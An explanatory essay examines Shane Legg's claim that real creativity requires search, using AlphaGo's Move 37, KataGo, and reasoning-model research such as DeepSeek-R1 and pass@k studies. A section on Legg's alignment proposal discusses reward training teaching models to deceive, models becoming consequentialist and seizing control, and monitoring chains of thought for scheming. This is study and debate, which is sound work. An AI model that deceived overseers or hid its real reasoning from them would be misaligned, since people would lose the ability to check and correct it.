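# Shane Legg's claim that real creativity requires search, and the example of AlphaGo's Move 37

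## What Shane Legg said in October 2023

Shane Legg, a computer scientist, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and is now Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the language models of the time were mimicking human data, and that he did not expect AI systems to truly step beyond their training data without powerful search.

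A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. To write, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats. After training on a large share of the internet, it can answer questions, translate and write computer code. A program that uses search instead generates many candidate moves, steps or solutions, evaluates them, and keeps or extends the best. A chess program, for example, tries thousands of continuations before it moves a piece.

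### The exchange with Patel

The exchange takes up a little over two minutes of a 44-minute interview, which Patel published as *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* on 26 October 2023. Patel began with an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward rather than by copying examples. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily with computing power. The chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, with little learning. Researchers succeeded at Go some 20 years later by combining large-scale search with self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself.

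Sutton wanted AI agents that "can discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. This is close to the point Legg later made, although Sutton did not argue that creativity depends on search in particular.

Patel suggested that language models cover the learning half, and asked whether they now needed search as well. Legg thought this was on the right track. He said foundation models (the large general-purpose networks that include language models) were "world models of a kind", but really creative problem solving also required searching. His example was Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. He said AlphaGo had picked out a move that was quite unlikely but plausible, and had then found by searching that it was very good. The move had not come from the human games in AlphaGo's data, he said.

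Legg then made the general claim that real creativity requires searching through spaces of possibilities to find the "hidden gems". He said current language models "don't really do that". They "really are mimicking the data", by which he meant all the human ingenuity in text from the internet. He granted that they can blend things, such as by doing Harry Potter in the style of a Kanye West rap, even though no such rap existed before. But he said anything truly beyond blending required search, and he did not expect systems that "truly step beyond their training data" until there was "powerful search in the process".

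Paraphrases of this answer lose some of its qualifications. The newsletter *Can we achieve AGI by 2028?*, for example, paraphrases Legg as saying that data mimicry alone cannot produce true creativity in AI. That's close, but he was more careful. He spoke of "real creativity" and of doing something "truly creative", which leaves room for lesser kinds. He was describing "current" models, meaning those of 2023, and he allowed in passing that they could generalize in novel ways, which is much more than copying. He did not mention planning. His claim is about how a system finds good possibilities, which is separate from a model's ability to lay out steps toward a goal.

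Legg's claim is hard to test as he worded it. He said of searching for hidden gems, "That's what creativity is." If creativity means successful search, then it requires search by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Evidence could count only against the forecast about training data.

The phrase "in the process" can also be read in two ways. As Legg described it, AlphaGo searched at run time, while it was working on a position. But a system can also search during training, by trial and error. The results are stored in the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it does), so the network can later propose good options immediately. Sutton counted self-play as a form of learning, but someone else could reasonably call it search. Legg didn't say whether search during training would satisfy him.

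To find out whether Google DeepMind was already acting on the idea, Patel asked if it was training its new models in a completely different way from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Legg said he couldn't say much, but that the company was doing roughly the same sorts of scaling and training as others in the field, with its own tricks.

### The theory behind the remark

Legg had given his reasons about a minute before the question on search. Patel had noted that Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis included the idea of measuring intelligence with a compression test, in which a machine fills in words in a sample of text, and that developers now train language models in much the same way. Legg agreed that events had followed his thesis closely and explained why using AIXI, a theoretical agent that his thesis adviser, Marcus Hutter, had devised. AIXI was the subject of the thesis, according to the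 notice of Legg's defence at USI, a Swiss university (*Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008).

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) built AIXI by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent in an uncertain world if the true probabilities of each action's outcomes are known. Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, predicts how a sequence will continue when the true probabilities are unknown. AIXI uses Solomonoff's predictions in place of the true probabilities that decision theory requires.

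The predictor $\xi$ is a weighted average of the predictions made by every hypothesis $\mu$ about the source of the sequence that a computer program could express. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* gives each hypothesis a starting weight of roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. This is a form of Occam's razor, since a hypothesis that needs 10 more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. Each new observation then shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted it well.

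On its own, $\xi$ is passive and only predicts. To turn it into an agent, Hutter adds actions, rewards and a search over possible futures. At time $t$, looking ahead as far as time $m$, AIXI chooses the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_t\ldots e_m \mid \text{history},\, a_t\ldots a_m)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $e$ is what the agent perceives in return, and $r$ is the reward that comes with it. The formula describes a tree of possible futures. Where the agent chooses, the formula takes the best branch (the $\max$). Where the environment responds, it averages over the possible responses, weighting each by its probability under $\xi$ (the sum). The agent then performs the first action of the best plan, sees what happens, and calculates again.

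This search considers every possibility, which takes an impractical amount of computation. With only two possible actions and two possible responses per step, the tree has four branches after one step and more than a million after ten. Hutter acknowledged that AIXI is also uncomputable, so it could not be built even if the search were practical. Any real system has to approximate both the predictor and the search.

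Both halves of Legg's answer to Patel follow from this picture. A language model is an approximate sequence predictor. The text it generates mimics what people might plausibly have written, because predicting the next piece of a sequence does not favor a better continuation over a more typical one. But building the predictor is also most of the work. Legg said that, given a fantastically good one, getting to a very powerful and very general system was "just sort of another step".

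Legg thought language models had already solved a lot of the problem, though his remark about search can sound like a dismissal of them. He thought that besides search, they lacked episodic memory, the human ability to learn a specific fact quickly and recall it the next day. When Patel asked whether scale alone would fix that, Legg said he thought the solution would be architectural. Still, he said of the shortcomings they discussed, "I don't see any big blockers." He put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%.

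Legg's step from AIXI to creativity leaves out the reward signal, though. Hutter's agent needs one as well as search, and Legg mentioned both when he described AIXI, but he mentioned only search in his answer on creativity. Searching a space of possibilities achieves nothing without a way to recognize the good ones. In Go, the rules determine who has won, but it's much less obvious what would judge a poem or a new scientific concept.

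The theory also does not show that search is necessary. AIXI is an ideal agent with unlimited computation, and a limited system might make some of the same discoveries without search.

### Step-by-step reasoning about ethics

Right after the exchange on search, Patel asked what it would take to align human-level and superhuman AI, that is, to make such systems act on the values people want them to have. Legg's proposal closely resembled his account of creativity. He said a person facing a difficult ethical decision should list the possible actions, work out the consequences of each, judge them against a set of values, and then choose, rather than do the first thing that comes to mind. He wanted AI systems to do the same, using a good world model to predict the consequences.

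Legg said that sampling from a foundation model, by contrast, was "blurting out the first thing". He compared it to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, instinctive thinking, and said AI needed a System 2, the slow and deliberate kind. Training on feedback from people or other AI models could improve the instincts, but he doubted the result would be robust, because such training acts on only some parts of an enormous range of possible behavior. Generating options, evaluating them against ethical principles and acting on the best one is search in the sense defined above.

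Patel objected that people who worry about alignment mainly fear that an advanced system will care about the wrong effects of its actions, not that it will fail to understand them. He asked what would make a model follow the ethics that the ethicists chose, when a model that has read Mao's books understands Maoist ethics too. Legg replied that developers have to specify the principles, and that people have to check the system's reasoning to make sure it follows them consistently. Patel then asked whether rewarding a model for seeming to follow the principles could train it to deceive. Legg conceded that reinforcement "does have some dangerous aspects" and said that checking the reasoning process was more robust.

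These answers divided readers of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The member who started the thread *Shane Legg interview on alignment* was delighted, and thought Legg had offered a concrete and viable proposal much like their own idea of an internal review for agents built on language models. Another member answered that a better world model and the ability to reflect are capabilities, and obviously don't solve alignment. Another objection was that Legg's approach would make models more consequentialist, meaning more inclined to pick whatever action brings about a desired outcome, when much of the case for optimism rested on current models not behaving that way. One reply was that a model could equally deliberate about whether it is breaking a rule, which wouldn't push it toward seizing control in the same way.

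The transcript supports the critics on the main point. Legg said a lot about how a model could come to understand ethics but very little about what would make it act on that understanding. The member who had praised the proposal conceded this later in the thread. But the critics who called the whole proposal a capabilities upgrade did not address the human checking, which is itself a safeguard as long as the reasoning people read is the reasoning that drives the model's choices.

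### What he has said since

Legg stated that condition himself two years later, when the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him for Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). By then developers had built what he called "thinking AIs", which write out a chain of thought before they answer. He presented his ethics proposal again under the name "system two safety", and added that someone has to check whether the visible reasoning accurately reflects what the system is trying to do. The idea has stayed current at his company. When the DeepMind Institute opened in September 2026 with Legg as a director, one of its first essays, by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, was about keeping models' chains of thought readable so that people can monitor them for scheming and deception.

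Fry also asked where AI systems still fell short. Legg named continual learning, which is the ability to pick up new skills over an extended period, and some weaknesses in reasoning, especially visual reasoning, such as judging which of two cars in a picture is really bigger. He suggested more data of particular kinds and changes to algorithms and architecture, including something like episodic memory. He didn't list search among the things missing or take back his 2023 claim, and they didn't return to Move 37.

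Legg came closest to the subject when he separated two levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can do what people typically can, and he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. "Full AGI", which he expected three to six years after that, could also invent new theories in physics or compose incredible symphonies. He said a machine could reach the minimal level before anyone knew all the recipes and algorithms behind such feats. He did not say whether search was one of them. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that it was still premature to declare AGI achieved, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

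### The claims to be tested

Legg's argument runs from a single example to a general rule, and its parts can stand or fall separately. Search could have produced Move 37 even if other systems reach new ideas by other means. Language models could have been mimics in 2023 and have become something else since. Put as premises, the claims are these:

1. AlphaGo found Move 37 through search, and did not take it from its data of human games.
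2. Language models, at least those of 2023, only imitate and blend the human data they learned from.
3. No system will truly step beyond its training data without powerful search.

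## Where AlphaGo's Move 37 came from

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first game and played Black in the second, on 10 March. Its 19th move, the 37th of the game counting both players, baffled almost everyone watching.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Lee had a stone on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line, which pressed Lee's stone toward the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and learn to use it on the third or fourth line. On the fifth, it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side, while the player who makes the move gains influence over the center that may never turn into points.

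Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the broadcast, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Others thought the move must be a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, was watching in DeepMind's London office. In an account he wrote for *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), he recalls that the colleague narrating the match was taken aback and paused, and that people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised the team, needed about ten seconds to see how the stone connected with the 18 black ones already on the board. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game and won the match 4–1.

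David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, later called Move 37 a brilliant move that made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board and won the game. Most people know that version of the story. Legg adds that AlphaGo found the move by searching, and testing that claim means looking at how the program chose its moves.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly $10^{360}$ possible sequences, too many for any computer to check. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo reduced the search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network selects moves to consider, and a value network evaluates a position without playing the game to its end.

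The policy network gives each legal move a probability. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online server, until it could predict the human's move in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. This network only imitated human moves, which made it the part of AlphaGo most like the language models Legg described. But Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that the goal was to beat the best human players, "not just mimic them".

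The team therefore trained a second copy by reinforcement learning. It played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from its wins more likely and the moves from its losses less likely. The new copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. By 2016, it had also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, even though it did no search during play and Pachi searched with 100,000 simulations per move.

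The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team had the improved policy network play millions of games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict each game's result. Training on whole games had worked badly because the network memorized their results.

Monte Carlo tree search joins these parts together. It builds a tree of possible continuations through many simulations, each of which has four steps:

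1. Starting from the current position, AlphaGo follows the branches it has already explored, choosing among them by a fixed rule, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. If simulations have reached that position often enough, AlphaGo adds it to the tree, and the policy network gives each legal move there a starting probability, or prior.
3. AlphaGo evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a quick playout to the end of the game using a much faster and cruder policy.
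4. It uses the result to update the visit count and the average value of every move along the path.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that it has visited most. The rule in the first step chooses the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. $P(a)$ is its prior, $N(a)$ is its number of visits, and the sum is the total number of visits to all available moves. The constant $c$ controls how much the program explores. AlphaGo's developers set it to 5 for the match against Fan Hui.

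The second term is an exploration bonus, which grows with a move's prior and shrinks the more often the program visits that move. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explained to Dwarkesh Patel in *Eric Jang* that a player who knew the whole tree would need only the average value. The program needs the bonus because it is still building the tree and has to try some moves before it knows what they are worth.

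AlphaGo took its priors from the original network, which imitated human moves, because it played better with that network than with the stronger copy trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presumed the reason was that humans consider a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. So AlphaGo began each search by favoring roughly the moves a human would consider.

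### How an unlikely move gets its chance

A made-up example shows what the rule does to a move that no human is likely to play. Suppose there are only two candidates. The rival has a prior of 0.3 and a steady value of 0.05, equivalent to a 52.5% chance of winning. The other has a prior of 1 in 10,000, and because AlphaGo has not tried it yet, its value starts at 0. After $n$ simulations, all spent on the rival, the scores are

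$$\text{untried: } 0.0005\sqrt{n} \qquad\qquad \text{rival: } 0.05 + \frac{1.5\sqrt{n}}{1+n}$$

The untried move takes about 15,400 simulations to rank first and get its first visit. With a prior of 1 in 4, it would get the second simulation of the search.

If the move's value comes out at 0.10 and stays there, every further simulation goes to it. It passes the rival's visit count after about 31,000 simulations in total, and from then on AlphaGo would choose it. If its value comes out at −0.05, the move does not get a second visit until about simulation 172,000.

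The real search was more complicated, because AlphaGo had hundreds of legal moves to choose from, rescaled the network's probabilities before using them as priors, and ran many simulations in parallel. But it could easily run tens of thousands of simulations, since a single processor thread could play about 1,000 rollouts a second and the version that beat Fan Hui had 1,202 processors.

Move 37 fits Legg's claim that creativity requires search well. A low prior probability makes the search slower to explore a move but doesn't rule it out. A program that played whichever move the network trained to imitate human players rated most likely would never have chosen Move 37.

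Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argued that the value network must have correctly rated the positions after the move highly. The rollout policy had learned from human games, so the move's high value must have come from self-play. Bailey also pointed out that the search might never have sampled the move.

The argument about the value network is mostly persuasive, but it leaves out the effects of lookahead and rollouts. A move's average value includes evaluations of positions many turns later, so looking ahead can reveal strengths that the network's initial evaluation misses. Rollouts are also scored by the rules of Go, so they can favor a move even if the rollout policy would rarely choose it. Dividing the credit exactly would require the visit counts and evaluations from the search that produced Move 37.

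### The meaning of "1 in 10,000"

Just after the match, Google reported the best-known figure about Move 37, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, based on DeepMind's data. This is an estimate of human behavior, and it most likely came from the policy network, which was built to make such estimates. It doesn't measure how brilliant the move was, though people often repeat it as if it did. Most moves with a probability that low are bad, since a typical position has a couple of hundred legal moves and a sensible player would not consider most of them.

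The figure is also consistent with humans occasionally playing such moves. If each of the 30 million positions in the training data had offered one move with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, people would have played about 3,000 of them.

In game 4, Lee's move 78 wedged a white stone between two black ones. Google gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, the same as Move 37. AlphaGo played badly afterward and lost its only game of the match. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reported that Silver canceled the next day's activities so the team could look for a bug, but they found nothing. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, said the problem was that Lee had come up with an ingenious move.

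The selection rule suggests why AlphaGo might have missed move 78. The search uses the policy network's priors for the opponent's moves as well as AlphaGo's own. If the network gave move 78 such a low probability, AlphaGo would have run few simulations of it while choosing its earlier moves. The search that found Move 37 may therefore have overlooked move 78 because its priors were learned from human games.

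The figure supports Legg's statement that the move had not come from the human games, because a network trained to reproduce those games gave it a probability close to zero. The exact position was also almost certainly new, so AlphaGo had no earlier game to copy.

### The evidence from KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu, and most serious players now train against it, according to Jang. In a LessWrong discussion, Wu wrote that a recent KataGo network gives Move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, which makes it an obvious candidate. He concluded that the move is intuitive rather than one a program finds by deep search.

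Wu's reason is that the move involves no critical tactics and the shapes that might result are easy to foresee, but it is hard to judge whether those shapes will prove useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. Wu doubted that any program or person could settle that by calculation alone. Wu said modern Go programs are superhuman at this kind of judgment but weakest at deep, sharp tactics, where top professionals can still occasionally out-calculate them.

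Wu also considered the move less important than Silver did. The move was good and very surprising, but it did not decide the game. KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over Move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good. Wu's evidence on these points is better than the 2016 commentary because KataGo directly compares the moves played with the alternatives, while the commentators were judging a kind of play that nobody had seen before.

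The evidence is weaker on where the move came from, because KataGo is a later program with different training. Its 25% prior for the move reflects what a modern network has learned, while AlphaGo's policy network had learned to imitate amateurs. In the worked example, the search tries the move almost immediately with a prior like KataGo's, but only after thousands of simulations with a prior of 1 in 10,000. KataGo therefore shows that a program can find Move 37 without searching at run time, but not that AlphaGo did.

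A good reply on Legg's behalf is that KataGo's intuition is itself a product of search. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learned by playing against itself. It used tree search to choose its moves, then trained its network on the results of those searches.

### How search gets into the weights

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced in October of that year, shows most clearly how this works. It started from random play and never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that outputs both move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$. For each move in self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, and turned the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, $\pi$. These usually favored much stronger moves than $p$ did. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

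$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes the network for wrongly predicting the winner, $z$. The second penalizes it when its instant probabilities differ from those the search produced. The third keeps the weights, $\theta$, from growing too large, and $c$ here is a separate constant that sets the strength of this penalty.

After each round, the network immediately proposes some of the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from there. Silver has described self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

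Elo ratings show how much each kind of search contributes to playing strength. A 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The figures for the human-trained network and for 2015 AlphaGo on one machine come from the 2016 paper. The rest come from the AlphaGo Zero paper, whose scale is tied to the earlier one.

| Player | Search at run time? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's human-trained policy network alone | No | 1,517 |
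| AlphaGo in 2015, on one machine | Yes | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo as it beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo as it beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero still relies heavily on search during play, even though its network was trained on the results of search. Without search, its rating drops by 2,130 Elo points, and the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

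But the network is also strong on its own. It rates only 89 Elo points below the version that beat the European champion, and that version searched using 176 graphics processors. By the Elo formula, the network should win about 37% of games against that version without looking ahead at all. It rates about 1,500 points above the network that had learned only from humans. Search during training can't account for that whole gap, because some of it comes from better network design, which Silver and colleagues found made a large difference by itself.

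### Which kind of search found the move

The AlphaGo version that played Lee came between these two designs. The team trained this version's value network on fast games that the full program, including search, played against itself, and repeated this process several times. Silver and colleagues call this an initial step toward AlphaGo Zero. So before the match began, search had shaped how AlphaGo evaluated positions, although its initial estimates of which moves to consider still came from human games.

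Legg's first premise therefore holds if "search" includes both search at run time and search during training. Search at run time led AlphaGo to play a move to which the network trained on human games had given a very low probability. This was possible because the value network could identify good positions, which it had learned to do from self-play guided by search.

A recent KataGo network suggests Move 37 immediately, so finding the move doesn't require search at run time. Move 37 is therefore weak evidence that a system must search while it works on a problem in order to go beyond human examples. It much better supports the broader idea that search has to happen at some point, since AlphaGo and KataGo both depended on trial and error with a clear winner at the end of every game.

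## Whether reasoning models do what Legg called search

When Legg spoke to Patel in October 2023, no company had released a reasoning model. These are language models trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to reason at length in writing before they answer. Within weeks, people outside OpenAI were guessing that the company had something similar, and some quoted Legg to explain how it might work.

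### The Q* rumors

On 22 November 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI had made a breakthrough called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve math problems it had not seen before. Reuters described the math as grade-school level. OpenAI published no details, so outsiders looked for clues in older research, and many guessed that Q* used tree search like AlphaGo's.

A LessWrong post, *Possible OpenAI’s Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, collected some of these guesses from Twitter. It quoted Legg's line that "to do really creative problem solving you need to start searching" and included a statement by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that the company's Gemini model would combine strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. The author concluded that Google DeepMind was working on something similar to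 Q*.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed the remark in more detail on 7 December, in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project*, where he quoted the Move 37 passage at length. He took Legg to mean that a language model might explore thousands of responses before choosing one, instead of just predicting the most likely next piece of text. Lee had no inside sources, but his educated guess was that Q\* combined a language model with AlphaGo-style search. He doubted that Q\* was the crucial step to AGI.

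Few papers quote Legg directly, and not all of those that do agree with him. *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (Nair, Gizzi and Sinapov, 2024) quotes the remark to argue that search is only part of creativity. It uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's division of creativity into exploring a space of ideas, combining familiar ideas, and transforming the space itself, and argues that Legg's search matches only the first. Its example is a robot that has to move beans without a spoon. If the robot doesn't represent a glass as something that can hold beans, searching its known options won't help, and it has to add a new one. This argument fairly limits what the AlphaGo example shows, since the rules of Go fix the options in advance. It applies less clearly to text, where a new concept is still a string of words that a model could in principle write.

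The 2025 Brettworks blog post *Resonant Thoughts* reprinted Legg's lines on hidden gems and mimicry from a book of Patel's interviews but drew no conclusion from them.

### The same argument from other people

Other well-known researchers were making much the same argument. The AI Explained YouTube video *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?* used clips of Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, both then at OpenAI, and did not quote Legg.

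Karpathy said that language models were still at AlphaGo's first stage, imitating people, which could make them only about as good as the people they imitated. He said the main obstacle to the second stage, self-improvement, was the lack of a reward that, like winning in Go, can be calculated automatically and with little computing power. Sutskever said that "every single stunning example of creativity in AI" came from reinforcement learning. He meant it partly as a warning, because a creative system acting in the real world might find solutions that people don't understand.

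Hassabis's view was closest to Legg's. In *Demis Hassabis*, he told Patel that large models were probably necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and that his company was working on "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms on top". AlphaZero is the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. He added that a better model needs less search. He roughly estimated that older chess programs evaluated millions of possibilities per move, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a top human player a few hundred.

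These versions would lead a developer to build different systems. Hassabis wanted search at run time, while Karpathy and Sutskever credited trial and error during training. Karpathy also named something Legg's answer on creativity left out, a way to tell good results from bad ones.

### Four methods that people call search

By the time of the Q* rumors, researchers had already published the simplest method, which is to sample many answers and pick one. In 2021, as Understanding AI recounts, OpenAI had a language model write 100 worked answers to a grade-school math problem. A second model, the verifier, rated each one, and the system returned the answer with the highest rating. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger working alone. The gain comes from simple probability. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the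 chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 tries. Repeated sampling is search as defined earlier, but it never builds on a promising start, and its results depend on how well the verifier identifies correct answers.

Tree search fixes the first of these problems by evaluating partial answers. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), a language model proposes several next steps in its reasoning and rates how promising each one looks. A conventional search program then decides which to extend and when to go back. Lee showed why this might help by asking GPT-4 to seat 15 wedding guests at five tables, given a list of who refused to sit with whom. GPT-4 filled three tables sensibly, but three of the remaining guests couldn't sit with one another and only two tables were left. None of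 its choices was wrong on its own, so it needed to undo several and try again. Tree search is clearly search, and it is the method most like AlphaGo's.

A model can also backtrack by itself within one long piece of text. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a small model on written records of simple search programs, including their wrong turns. It searched 25% more accurately than a model trained only on the best route to each solution. After further training, it solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original programs could solve.

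Whether one long chain counts as search depends on what the model writes. If it tries an approach, finds a flaw and switches to another, it is generating and evaluating candidates one after another, though no outside program keeps track of them. If it goes straight to an answer, it isn't searching, however long the text. A single chain also has the advantage of keeping failed attempts in the model's view. Lee objected in his article that Tree of Thoughts removes that text when it jumps to another branch, so the model can't learn from the failed attempt.

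The last method, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, changes the model itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a model trained to predict text and gave it no worked examples of reasoning, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. That is close to Legg's complaint about mimicry. The training repeats these steps:

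1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives it a reward $r_i$.
3. The training program scores each answer relative to the group, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

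Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and only one of the 16 answers is correct. That answer scores about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 fail, the scores are all zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question.

Over 10,400 steps of this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a vote among several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's written reasoning also grew much longer, and at one point in training it suddenly began to write "wait" more often as it went back over its steps. The training is itself a form of search, and the trained model can also search at run time by backtracking, which nobody had explicitly taught it.

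### Why tree search worked better for Go than for text

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search early in the project but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the two reasons in DeepSeek's report. First, text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess. Second, limiting how far the search extended each node could make it manageable, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were better only than similar ones.

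Eric Jang, the roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo, gave Dwarkesh Patel a similar explanation in 2026. In Go, a program can evaluate a position concretely because every game ends in a win or a loss, and the number of legal moves is limited. AlphaGo's rule for choosing which move to explore relies on counting visits to each move. Text can continue in so many ways that a program will most likely never sample the same continuation twice, so the counts are of little use. Such a rule might also favor steps that are obviously correct but don't lead to a solution.

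Language models get less precise feedback than Go programs that use tree search. The search gives the program a better choice to learn from at every move. Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards or penalizes a language model's whole text, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, without showing which tokens mattered.

Jang said it was still unclear whether tree search would work for language models. He thought that some form of looking ahead might return, perhaps in mathematics, where it is easier to back up and see which paths look good. *DeepSearch* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It put tree search back into the training of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of math benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. DeepSeek's failure shows that a strong reasoning model doesn't need tree search, but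 tree search may still help one.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning may only make a model better at producing answers it could already produce. This possibility is a harder problem for anyone who sees reasoning models as an answer to Legg. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after the training. They gave each model $k$ tries at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any try was correct, a measure called pass@$k$. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered math, programming and questions about images.

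Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 tries. One trained model was nearly 30% ahead with one try and still fell behind as the number of tries grew.

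A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on a single try rises from 2% to 45%. With 128 tries, however, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost always solves the first and never solves the second.

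More tries also give a model more chances to guess correctly by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 of the hardest grade-school problems, and for 24 of them it produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. They also found that the base models could already generate the trained models' chains of reasoning. They contrasted this with Go and Atari, where reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies.

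The contrast with Go is weaker than it looks. AlphaGo's human-trained network gave Move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, if that figure did come from the network. Sampling 10,000 moves from it would therefore have had a 63% chance of producing Move 37 at least once, so by the standard of pass@$k$, the network could already produce the move. It lacked a way to recognize the move as good, which pass@$k$ supplies by assuming a perfect checker. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore give Legg some support. An imitative model contains good solutions that it rarely produces, and a system that generates many candidates and checks them can find some that reinforcement learning has made the model less likely to try.

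*ProRL* (2025) disputed the conclusion about limits, arguing that models trained for long enough do find solutions that the base model does not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limits to a missing training signal on the hardest problems. When every attempt fails, the standard method has nothing to reward, so it cannot learn from the problems that would require new reasoning. The paper proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, and argues that this can take a model beyond the limits of its base model.

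*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers the best explanation of the losses. It sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and traces the losses to those it solves rarely but would solve at least once in many tries. The training commits the model to one way of answering, and the rare correct solutions disappear. The paper's fix preserves these solutions but does not produce any that the base model lacks.

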